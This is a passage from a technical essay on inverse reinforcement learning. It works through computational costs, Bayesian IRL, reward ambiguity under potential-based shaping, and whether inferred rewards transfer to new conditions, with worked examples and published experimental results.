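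Suppose the learner starts with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$ in the original yard. Both routes then have a return of −5, so the model goes around the mud half the time and averages 0.5 mud crossings, while the walker averages 0.1. The mud feature counts crossings with a minus sign, so the gradient for $w_2$ is $-0.1 - (-0.5) = 0.4$. If the learner holds $w_1$ fixed and adds the gradient to $w_2$, the penalty for mud rises to 2.4 and the return through the mud falls to −5.4. The model now goes around with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60.

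| Steps taken | $w_2$ | Return through the mud | Share going around | Gradient for $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −5.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.40 | −5.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.70 | −5.70 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2.93 | −5.93 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3.70 | −6.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The share rises slowly towards the walker's 0.9, which it reaches when $w_2$ is about 4.2. Adjusting both weights would be faster. The gradient for $w_1$ at the start is −0.8, and a single unit step on both weights raises the share to 0.88. In either case, the learner has to work out the agent's behaviour again after every step, because any change in the weights changes the expected features. This recalculation is quick in a yard with two routes.

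### Too many routes to list

Computing the expected features by listing every path quickly becomes impractical because the number of paths grows so fast with the size of the problem. On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, a shortest path between opposite corners consists of four moves across and four down in some order, which makes 70 paths. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, there are about 35 billion shortest paths, and longer paths add to the total. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) warns that the sum over all paths may be intractable in most problems.

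Barnes and colleagues compare route learning to ordinary classification. A program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories computes a score for each category and divides each score by the total. In route learning, the categories are all the valid routes from the origin to the destination, and there are infinitely many if routes may contain loops.

Dynamic programming avoids the list by using the fact that routes share squares. Let $Z(s)$ be the sum of $e^{\text{return}}$ over all routes from square $s$ to the goal, with $Z = 1$ at the goal itself. Every route starts with some action $a$ that leads to a next square $s'$, so

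$$Z(s) = \sum_{a} e^{r(s,a)} \, Z(s')$$

The learner works backwards from the goal to compute a value $Z(s)$ for every square $s$. The probability of taking action $a$ in square $s$, which leads to square $s'$, is then $e^{r(s,a)} Z(s') / Z(s)$. The learner next works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to compute how often the agent visits each square on average. Adding up the features of those visits gives the expected features. For the shortest paths on the 20-by-20 grid, the backward pass needs one term for each of the 760 possible moves across or down, instead of one for each of the 35 billion routes.

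Ziebart and colleagues used this method on the roads around Pittsburgh, treating over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They had location data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53% of the 7,403 trips held back for testing. The fastest route by expected travel time matched that closely on 43% of them. To save computation, they trained on a smaller class of reasonably good routes instead of all routes up to a given length.

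Even with dynamic programming, adjusting the weights once can require solving many decision problems. Each destination makes a slightly different decision process, so the learner has to run the backward pass separately for every destination in the data. According to Barnes and colleagues, information in the standard method also spreads outwards from the destination one segment at a time, so a network many segments across needs at least that many sweeps.

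Loops can also make the sum over routes infinite. Suppose a junction has two detours that lead back to it, each with a penalty of 0.5. There are $2^k$ ways to take $k$ detours, each with weight $e^{-0.5k}$, so their combined weight is about $1.21^k$, which grows without limit. The sum is finite only if each detour's penalty is more than $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues found that training tended to become unstable when the penalties came close to zero, and they had to choose starting values, step sizes and stopping points carefully.

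### The cost of one solve

The total cost of inference is roughly

$$\text{total cost} = \text{outer steps} \times \text{cost of one solve}$$

Rawat and Rust give how much computation it takes to solve a problem once when it has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. The simplest method starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves all the values in repeated sweeps. Each sweep takes about $|A||S|^2$ operations, because any action might lead to any state. Each sweep also multiplies the error by the discount factor $\gamma$, so when $\gamma$ is 0.99, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 690 sweeps. Policy iteration instead alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It needs only a few rounds, but each takes about $|S|^3$ operations.

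For a 20-by-20 grid with four actions, one sweep takes about 640,000 operations, and 690 sweeps take about 440 million. Repeating this for 200 outer steps takes about 88 billion operations, which a modern computer can handle without much difficulty. If each action leads to one known square, a sweep takes about 1,600 operations and the whole inference takes about 220 million.

The number of states is a much bigger problem. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. Allowing only ten values for each gives $10^{14}$ states, too many to sweep even once. Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, called this the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. With two continuous state variables and one continuous action, for example, halving the permitted error multiplies the lower bound on the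 computation required by 32. Neural networks can help by estimating the value of a state from its features, but only in some classes of problem.

If the states are too numerous to list, or nobody knows the dynamics, the inner loop usually has to learn by trial and error, which can be slow even in tiny environments. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne and colleagues, 2023) uses a 5 by 5 grid, where dynamic programming easily finds the best policy. The paper reports that a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the long-run value of actions from experience, takes tens of thousands of steps on the same grid. If each solve took 30,000 steps, an outer loop of 200 adjustments would need 6 million steps.

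Cooke and colleagues also found that trial-and-error learning can fail on an inferred reward. They applied maximum entropy IRL to an optimal policy on the grid and obtained a reward function with the same optimal policy as the original. On average over 500 training runs of 50,000 steps each, the network made progress with the original reward, but with the inferred one it got stuck in one part of the grid and did not reach the goal. Two reward functions can therefore favour the same behaviour and still differ greatly in how hard they are to optimise.

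In their test, the network trained only after the inference had finished. The same failure inside the loop would distort the inferred reward. Suppose the yard's learner has reached $w_2 = 4.2$, which matches the walker, but a faulty inner loop returns a policy that always crosses the mud. The gradient for $w_2$ is then 0.9 instead of 0, and the learner raises a penalty that was already right. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) raise a related concern that the inferred reward may never give proper credit to situations the policy fails to explore. They propose learning the reward from expert data without a policy in the loop, but their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test this claim against standard IRL.

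### Bayesian inference and economics

Maximum entropy IRL produces a single set of weights. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, produces a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior distribution $p(w)$ and updates it with the demonstrations:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(w) \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_w(s,a')}}$$

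Here $Q^*_w(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how close to optimal the demonstrator is. To find $Q^*_w$, the learner has to solve the planning problem for $w$.

Nobody can evaluate this formula for every possible $w$, so programs usually draw samples. The sampler proposes a small change to the weights and compares how well the old and new weights explain the recordings. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse explanation with a probability equal to the new weights' probability divided by the old weights'. Suppose the current weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, with $\beta = 1$ and a prior that treats all weights alike. The ten crossings then have a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Raising $w_2$ to 3 increases this to about 0.016, so the sampler accepts. Lowering $w_2$ to 1 cuts it to about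 0.000005, so the sampler rejects the change more than 99% of the time. Even to reject a change, the sampler must first solve the reinforcement learning problem in the yard with the proposed weights.

The Bayesian formula uses only the best return available after each action, whereas maximum entropy IRL adds up all the routes. Finding the best return can take much less computation, especially on a road map, where it is a shortest-path problem. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated a drawback of the Bayesian formula with three equally good routes from A to B. One route leaves A on its own, and the other two share a first stretch before they divide. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The Bayesian formula divides the probability equally at each fork, so the separate route gets half and the others a quarter each, although the driver has no reason to prefer any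 of them.

In small environments the sampling is practical. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) describes a test on a mix of 20 recordings from two simulated experts with different tastes on a 10-by-10 grid. The program had to work out how many experts there were, which recordings belonged to each and what each expert's reward was. Every planning call made 100 sweeps over the grid. After 500 rounds of sampling, which took 134 seconds, the program had sorted all 20 recordings correctly.

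Spreading the work over eight processors cut the time for 100 rounds from 41 seconds to about 9, but the sorting became little better than chance. The processors' estimates drifted slightly apart, and the program then treated one expert as several. Katupilla and Lakshminath regard this as a fault in how they merged the results, and propose updating the weights centrally to fix it.

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues used Bayesian IRL to decide which demonstration to request next. On 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 grids, the program took about 20 seconds to draw 200 samples and about 6 seconds to choose the next starting square. It drew new samples after every demonstration. Tests on larger grids suggested that the Bayesian IRL step may be the bottleneck in scaling the method, and the researchers expect to need approximations for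 continuous environments.

The amount of computation required matters for Russell's proposal that machines should stay uncertain about what people want. Bajgar and colleagues describe Bayesian IRL as one way to implement that proposal. A machine that compares many possible rewards to decide when to ask has to plan for each one.

Modelling human mistakes requires more computation, because different biases generally lead to different policies. A learner that considers 10 reward functions, 5 strengths of temptation and 4 sets of beliefs about the world must solve 200 planning problems instead of 10. The richer error models that Christiano's puzzle requires would therefore make the inner loop more computationally intensive as well as harder to specify.

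Economists faced the same computational problem before machine learning researchers did. Rawat and Rust describe Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, which searches for the preferences that make the recorded choices most probable. For each trial set of preferences, an inner calculation finds the long-run value of every choice. This calculation typically uses a version of policy iteration. Each round of policy iteration takes about $|S|^3$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states, so the method becomes slow when there are many states. Economists have since developed estimators that solve the inner problem fewer times.

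### The exponential lower bound

Swamy and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper how bad the repeated solving can get. They describe IRL as a game in which one player chooses a reward function $f$ and the other chooses a policy $\pi$:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected return of a policy under $f$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The reward player looks for a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms the learner, and the policy player tries to close the gap. In most methods, including maximum entropy IRL, the reward changes gradually and the policy player finds the best policy for each new reward. In others, the reward player picks the reward that makes the gap largest in each round, and the policy player finds the best policy for the average of all the rewards so far. Both kinds solve a full reinforcement learning problem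 in every round.

The theorem states that for some environments, both kinds need on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions before the gap between their return and the demonstrator's falls to half the best possible return, where $T$ is the number of steps in the task. The proof uses a tree. At each step the agent takes one of $|A|$ branches, and after $T$ steps it reaches one of $|A|^T$ leaves, which is about 1.1 trillion leaves with 4 actions and 20 steps. The demonstrator always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward function gives 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the learner gets no information about which branch is right until it reaches a leaf. To find the rewarded leaf by trial and error, it may have to visit them all. Averaging past rewards doesn't help, because the averages may differ between leaves and the learner still has to check every leaf.

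One recording shows the right branch at every step, so a learner that copies it reaches the correct leaf without exploring. The reward learner has the same recording, but its inner loop doesn't use it and searches the tree from the top.

The theorem covers only the worst case, and the tree is an extreme case because paths that split never meet again. A 20-by-20 grid allows about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of 38 moves but has only 400 squares, so a learner can reuse what it learns about a square on one path when it plans another. Most practical tasks also give some reward or penalty along the way.

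The bound is also on interactions with the environment, so it doesn't apply to a learner that already knows the dynamics. With a map of the tree, it could start at the rewarded leaf and trace the branches back to the top in $T$ steps. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that highly optimised planners make the inner loop efficient for some problems. The small grids and Pittsburgh's road network were known environments. The exponential number of interactions is a problem mainly when the learner has to explore an unfamiliar environment and rewards are rare.

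### An easy problem turned into hard ones

Computer scientists often solve a problem by reducing it to one they can already solve. Swamy and colleagues object that IRL does this backwards, because it reduces the relatively easy problem of imitating an expert to repeatedly solving a hard reinforcement learning problem. The tree is the clearest example, since a single supervised learning step would have been enough.

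The objection is strongest when imitation is the only goal. Even then, the extra computation can be worthwhile if it exposes serious mistakes, as in the example with three rows. Swamy and colleagues accept that benefit but object to how much computation it takes. Their methods still infer a reward, and use the recordings to shorten the search.

Value learning aims to recover the reward, so a method that skips it is no substitute. Whether a reward function rationalises someone's behaviour depends on what else that person could have done, so some planning seems unavoidable. But checking that a policy is optimal is easier than finding an optimal one. If the learner has the demonstrator's whole policy and the dynamics, it can compute the policy's value under a candidate reward and check whether changing the action in any state would improve it. On the 20-by-20 grid, this takes solving one system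 of 400 linear equations and making 1,600 comparisons. Ng and Russell's first algorithm relied on a condition of this kind and had no inner loop. However, it requires the demonstrator's action in every state, and a few recordings leave most states out.

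## Whether an inferred reward holds in new conditions

Reward inference takes extra computation, which is useful mainly when conditions change. But the walker's ten crossings don't determine which reward a machine should use in a changed yard.

### Two rewards for one walker

The crossings determine only the difference $w_2 - 2w_1$, which is about 2.20. A walker who minds effort, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 4.20$, would go around nine times in ten, and so would a walker who hardly minds it, with $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 2.40$. Suppose a new fence adds two steps to the dry route, making it 7 steps long, 4 more than the muddy one.

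| | $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 4.20$ | $w_1 = 0.1$, $w_2 = 2.40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Return through the mud | −7.20 | −2.70 |
| Return around it, original yard | −5.00 | −0.50 |
| Predicted share going around, original yard | 90% | 90% |
| Return around it, fenced yard | −7.00 | −0.70 |
| Predicted share going around, fenced yard | 55% | 88% |

A copier predicts 90% in both yards. If the walker really minds effort, a reward learner that had settled on $w_1 = 0.1$ would do hardly better, predicting 88% in the fenced yard. Watching more crossings of the original yard would only make the figure of 2.20 more precise.

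A perfectly rational walker would reveal even less, because going around every time implies only that $w_2$ is at least $2w_1$. A noisily rational walker occasionally crosses the mud, and the frequency of these crossings measures how much better the dry route is. The guarantees in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly weaken as the demonstrator becomes less random.

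### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the general form of this ambiguity in 1999. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it matters for transfer. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

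This is potential-based shaping. Over a run of $T$ steps, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of 0, or the run is so long that discounting shrinks the last term to nothing, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. A noisily rational agent's behaviour doesn't change either, since it depends only on differences between returns.

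The walker's two candidate rewards differ in this way in the original yard, where switching from the first pair of weights to the second raises the return of both routes by 4.5. In the fenced yard, the same switch raises the muddy route's return by 4.5 and the dry route's by 6.3, so no choice of potentials can account for the difference between the rewards there.

Shaping can also cause much worse errors than a wrong percentage. Suppose $w_1 = 1$, and a square beside a bench on the dry route has a potential of 5 while all others have 0. Stepping onto the bench square then adds 5 to the reward, and stepping off it subtracts 5. A learner that stores rewards by state and action records the 5 as a bonus for stepping east from the square before the bench. If someone now blocks that step, a machine that tries it stays where it is but still collects 5, minus 1 for effort, every time, so its best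 policy is to push against the barrier forever. A learner that calculated the bonus from the square where the machine ends up would avoid this.

Other changes to the reward also leave the demonstrator's best behaviour the same, and some of them are harmless everywhere.

| Change to the reward | Best policy in the original environment | Best policy after the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by the same positive number | Same | Same |
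| Add the same amount to every step, if all runs are equally long | Same | Same |
| Add a shaping term, stored by state and action | Same | May differ |
| Change the reward of a place nobody can reach | Same | May differ if the place becomes reachable |

The equal-length condition matters because the yard's routes differ in length. A crossing ends at the door, so a bonus of 2 for every step would reward the walker for taking longer to get there.

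When a noisily rational demonstrator visits every state and the learner knows the demonstrator's full policy and level of noise, shaping is the only remaining ambiguity in the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit this result to Cao and colleagues (2021), among others. The result assumes that the model of the demonstrator is right, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about unknown planners.

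### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to allow only reward functions that depend on the agent's state and not on its actions. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, the learner usually recovers it up to a constant, and the recovered reward then holds under any dynamics.

Suppose each action has one certain outcome, and the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term $c(s)$. Then $c(s) = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for every state $s'$ that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. Since $c(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, all these states must have the same potential $\Phi$. Two states are linked if some state leads to both in one step. If a chain of links connects all the states, the potential is the same everywhere and $c$ is a constant.

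The links may not connect every state. On a chequered board where the agent must move one square at each step, every move changes the colour of the square it is on, so the dark squares can have one potential and the light squares another. Allowing the agent to stand still fixes this, because it can then reach both colours from any square in one step.

The walker's reward in the yard is also ambiguous, even though it depends only on the square. This is because each route, once chosen, allows only one next step. The walker incurs a penalty of $w_1$ for each square on the way and a further $w_2$ for each muddy one. If the walker could pause anywhere, an observer could infer the penalty for a wasted step from how rarely the walker paused.

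Restricting the reward to depend only on the state does not help when the true reward depends on actions. For example, a reward based only on the car's position cannot represent a driver's hatred of braking hard.

### Several environments

Watching the demonstrator in a second environment can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward. If the walker goes around on 55% of trips in the fenced yard, then $w_2 - 4w_1$ is about 0.20. Subtracting this from 2.20 gives $2w_1 = 2$, so $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ is 4.20. But a second yard where both routes were two steps longer would give 2.20 again, so the ambiguity would remain.

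For environments in general, there is an exact test of whether two of them differ enough. Let $P^0$ and $P^1$ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let $E$ be the matrix that assigns each state's potential to all the actions in that state. Two environments together determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\text{rank}\left[\,E - \gamma P^0, \;\; E - \gamma P^1\,\right] = 2|S| - 1$$

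The columns of each block list the shaping terms that are undetectable in that environment. On a grid of 400 squares, each environment has 400 independent shaping terms. Adding a constant is undetectable in both environments, so the combined list contains at most 799 independent changes. If it contains all 799, adding a constant is the only change that is undetectable in both.

Adding demonstrators in the same environment can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. Kim and colleagues narrowed down the possible rewards by adding imperfect demonstrators, but all of them acted under the same dynamics.

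The rank test also assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's policies exactly. Suppose the observer's estimate of the log-odds in each yard could be off by up to 0.3. If the detours are 2 and 4 steps longer than the muddy route, the error in $w_1$ could reach 0.3. If they are 2 and 3 steps longer, it could reach 0.6, because the observer divides the same error in log-odds by a smaller difference in detour length.

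Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where a reward inferred from two nearly identical environments fails badly in a third. There are two states, and the demonstrator wants to be in one of them. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the demonstrator behaves nearly at random in both. The two environments pass the rank test, yet the exact negative of the true reward fits both sets of behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment where actions do matter, a machine with this inferred reward would act to avoid the state the demonstrator wanted.

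They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle between the two sets of invisible changes. If the demonstrators are within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the sets once the shared constant is set aside. An angle of 10 degrees makes this bound about 66 times larger than an angle of 90 degrees does. The constant can be astronomical. Under noisy rationality, it includes the number of actions raised to the power $2 + 1/(1-\gamma)$, which for 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.99 is about $10^{61}$. The bound is a worst case, so it shows which environments are worth choosing but can't certify a machine for use.

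Their experiment supports the claim that the angle affects transfer. Two simulated experts walked on a grid, each with wind from a different direction. The researchers then tested the inferred reward under a third wind direction and with the meaning of the actions shifted. When the wind was stronger, the two training environments differed more and the inferred reward transferred better.

### Why a discriminator may hold no reward

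Some popular methods train something that looks like a reward function but is useless after training. For example, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D$ that a given state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner earns more reward when $D$ is higher, often according to the formula $\log D - \log(1 - D)$.

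Suppose the learner goes around the mud half the time, while the walker does so nine times in ten. With equal numbers of examples from each, the best discriminator assigns a probability of $0.9/(0.9 + 0.5)$, or 0.64, to going around and 0.17 to crossing. The rewards are 0.59 and −1.61, which push the learner towards going around. Once the learner also goes around nine times in ten, the best discriminator assigns 0.5 to both actions, and both rewards are 0.

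A perfectly trained discriminator therefore cannot guide the learner in a new yard. If training stops a little earlier, the discriminator reflects the learner's last mistakes in the old yard rather than the walker's preferences.

Fu and colleagues developed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to keep a usable reward. They gave the discriminator a fixed form with a learned function $f$:

$$D(s, a, s') = \frac{e^{f(s, a, s')}}{e^{f(s, a, s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

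The output still ends at 0.5, but now that happens when $e^f$ equals the demonstrator's probability for the action. In the yard, $f$ ends at −0.11 for going around and −2.30 for crossing. These are the log-probabilities a copier would learn, so a machine that used them as rewards in the fenced yard would repeat the old habit. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split the function into a reward for the state and a shaping term:

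$$f(s, a, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The shaping term can absorb the part of the inferred reward that depends on the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues proved that the remaining term, $g$, equals the true reward plus a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and there are enough links between states.

### The ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested whether an inferred reward still works when the robot's body changes, using a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. They inferred a reward from demonstrations of the intact ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The damaged ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its back legs. A policy copied from the intact ant with GAIL did not move the damaged ant forwards.

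Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) reused the test in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. They used a single demonstration and looked for the reward that made it most probable. The copied policy's score below comes from Fu and colleagues. The other scores come from Zeng and colleagues, who list the same AIRL score as the original paper.

| What the researchers moved to the damaged ant | Score |
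|---|---|
| The true reward | 320.15 |
| Maximum-likelihood reward, state only | 187.69 |
| f-IRL reward, state only | 156.45 |
| AIRL reward, state only | 130.3 |
| IQ-Learn reward, derived from long-run values | −1.04 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −58.8 |

The best inferred reward yielded 59% of what the true reward did. IQ-Learn is in the same family of methods as the inverse soft-Q learning that Li and colleagues showed to be equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. Its failure here is a reason not to assume that the reward implied by an imitation method will hold in new conditions.

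Zeng and colleagues also tried inferring the reward while the learner practised in the damaged body, still using the intact ant's demonstration. The score rose to 221.51. A developer who knows the new conditions in advance may therefore get better results by inferring the reward in those conditions than by reusing one already inferred elsewhere.

The ant is a favourable case because its task, running forwards, is easy to express as a reward that depends only on the state. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, where nothing changed between training and testing, restricting AIRL to such rewards cut its score from 1,840 to 892. The copied policy also wasn't retrained after the damage, while each reward in the table was used to train a policy in the damaged body.

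### Copying and inference on the same environments

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make a more even comparison in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested it under 1,000 new sets of dynamics. Some methods learned in one environment and others in up to ten. Their own method chose where to request each demonstration by estimating where one would give the most information about the reward.

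The table shows the largest loss of return in any unseen environment, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions. In the "even" sets, all ten training environments differed from one another by similar amounts. In the "uneven" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Training environments | Loss, even sets | Loss, uneven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference, choosing each environment | Up to ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
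| Reward inference, taking environments in turn | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, which copies one robust policy | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inference | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, reusing the discriminator's reward | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Behavioral cloning did better than reward inference when both were trained in only one environment. A reward with the wrong shaping can lead an agent to pursue rewards that don't exist, while a cloned policy at least repeats actions that made sense in the training environment. The discriminator's reward did worst of all, as the theory predicts.

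Copying also improved when the learner saw several environments. In the even sets, RIME performed much closer to the reward learners than to the single-environment copier, so most of the improvement came from seeing several environments. In the uneven sets, learning from ten environments taken in turn barely beat cloning from one, and reward inference did much better only when the learner chose the environments well.

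In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, the method often picked mazes with all the goals walled off, and these were some of the most useful. The demonstrator wandered at random in them, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. Without an initial tour of all the mazes, the method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking mazes in turn did with 100.

Villin and colleagues also proved that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, more demonstrations from those environments can't reduce the resulting error. Their demonstrators were programs that followed the assumed noise model exactly, so the experiment didn't test the effect of human error.

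### Borrowing evidence from other people

People want different things, and each person's record covers only a few situations. A viewer who always watches comedies, for example, gives no direct evidence about thrillers. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tran, Wan and colleagues pool many people's records and assume that a few shared patterns, mixed differently for each person, explain their choices. This lets them estimate the viewer's taste in thrillers from the records of people with similar tastes in comedy.

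One study tested whether inferred rewards hold in new conditions by offering each user of a simulated recommendation service less and less of their favourite genre. Cloning was competitive before the change but got worse as the selection became less like the original. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the time users spent in situations missing from their own records, two methods that inferred each user's reward separately lost about 17 percentage points of the achievable return. The pooled method showed no clear decline, with an estimated gain of 2.6 points and a margin of error that included zero.

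Tran and colleagues remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that the average reward over actions in each state, under fixed weights, equals a known number. Such an assumption is harmless in the original environment but can determine the prediction in a new one. In the yard, fixing $w_1$ at 1 or at 0.1 would fit the crossings equally well, but the predictions once the fence went up would be 55% and 88%, respectively.

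*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the ambiguity in advance, by setting the reward for giving no treatment in a sepsis simulator. It then compares two ways of transferring the reward to patients whose condition changes differently. Estimating the reward first and then the new long-run values gave an average squared error of 83.38 in those values, while estimating both together reduced it to 6.74. Yet the resulting treatment policy hardly improved, as its loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. More accurate values matter only where they change a decision, so a transfer test should measure what the machine does.

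### Results that would settle the matter

Programs supplied the demonstrations in all of these experiments, and researchers knew the true reward because they had written it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real behaviour have yet to be done. The most informative next experiment would record people in several environments, change the conditions, and compare each machine's choices with what the same people did in the new conditions and what they endorsed on reflection.

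The copier in such an experiment should get the same variety of demonstrations as the reward learner and a description of the new conditions. Rawat and Rust make a similar point in economics, where a purely descriptive model can predict a policy's effect if past policies varied enough. In the yard, the log-odds of going around are $w_2$ minus $w_1$ times the length of the detour. A copier that knew the detour's length could fit that straight line as easily as a reward learner and would make the same predictions for longer detours.

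Reward learners and copiers would perform differently when the new conditions called for a plan that nobody had demonstrated, such as laying planks or choosing between two muddy patches. The extra computation for reward learning would be worthwhile if reward learners still clearly outperformed well-informed copiers as the changes grew larger, with features chosen before anyone saw the test. If the copiers did as well, inferring rewards would need a justification other than transfer.

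## Ways to avoid the repeated reinforcement learning

A developer who wants a reward that works in new conditions first has to infer it. The standard method spends most of its computation on an inner loop that finds the best policy again after every change to the reward. Much of this work is repetitive, because a small change to the reward's weights usually changes the best policy only slightly. A learner could instead keep its current policy and improve it a little each time.

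### Updating the policy and the reward together

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, works this way. It combines maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network as the reward, and policy optimisation from samples, as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) summarises it. The gradient depends on how an ideal agent with the current reward would behave, but the learner has only a half-trained policy. It therefore runs that policy and gives each run $\xi$ the weight

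$$\frac{e^{\text{return}(\xi)}}{q(\xi)}$$

where $q(\xi)$ is the run's probability under the policy that produced it.

Suppose the current reward weights in the yard are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 4.2$. The ideal agent for these weights goes around the mud 90% of the time, but the half-trained policy does so only half the time, so ten trial crossings by the policy include about five of each kind. A dry crossing has a return of −5 and a muddy one −7.2, so each dry crossing counts $e^{2.2}$, or about nine, times as much as a muddy one. The weighted share of dry crossings is therefore about 90%, which matches the ideal agent. But a policy that goes around the mud once in a thousand crossings would probably produce no dry crossings in ten, and weighting can't help if there are none to weight, so the policy has to be updated as the reward changes.

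GAIL similarly alternates between updating its discriminator and updating its policy. Zeng and colleagues warn that such adversarial training can be unstable and sensitive to its settings, and the finished discriminator is not useful as a reward.

Their own algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, keeps a proper reward function with parameters $\theta$. In each round, the learner computes the long-run values of its current policy and shifts the policy towards the actions with higher values. It then runs the new policy once, draws one demonstration, and changes the reward by

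$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r(s_t^E, a_t^E) - \sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $E$ marks the demonstration and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the bracket is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the learner's. This is the gradient from maximum entropy IRL, except that a partly improved policy stands in for the best one.

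In the yard example, suppose the learner again starts from $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$ and keeps $w_1$ fixed, but the policy's log-odds move only halfway to their best value after each change to $w_2$. After ten steps $w_2$ is 3.85, compared with 3.70 when the learner solved the problem fully every time. The lagging policy crosses the mud more often than the best policy for the current weights would, which keeps the gradient larger. In both versions, $w_2$ approaches 4.2.

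In a harder problem, the lag could grow until the gradient pointed the wrong way. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by changing the reward more slowly than the policy improves. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap, in round $k$, between the values of the learner's policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. One improvement step multiplies the gap by at most $\gamma$, and changing the reward adds at most some amount $c$, so

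$$e_k \le \gamma e_{k-1} + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_k \le \gamma^k e_0 + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

When $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap settles at no more than $100c$. Since $c$ shrinks with the step size $\alpha$, the developer can keep the policy as close to the best one as they want by taking small enough reward steps.

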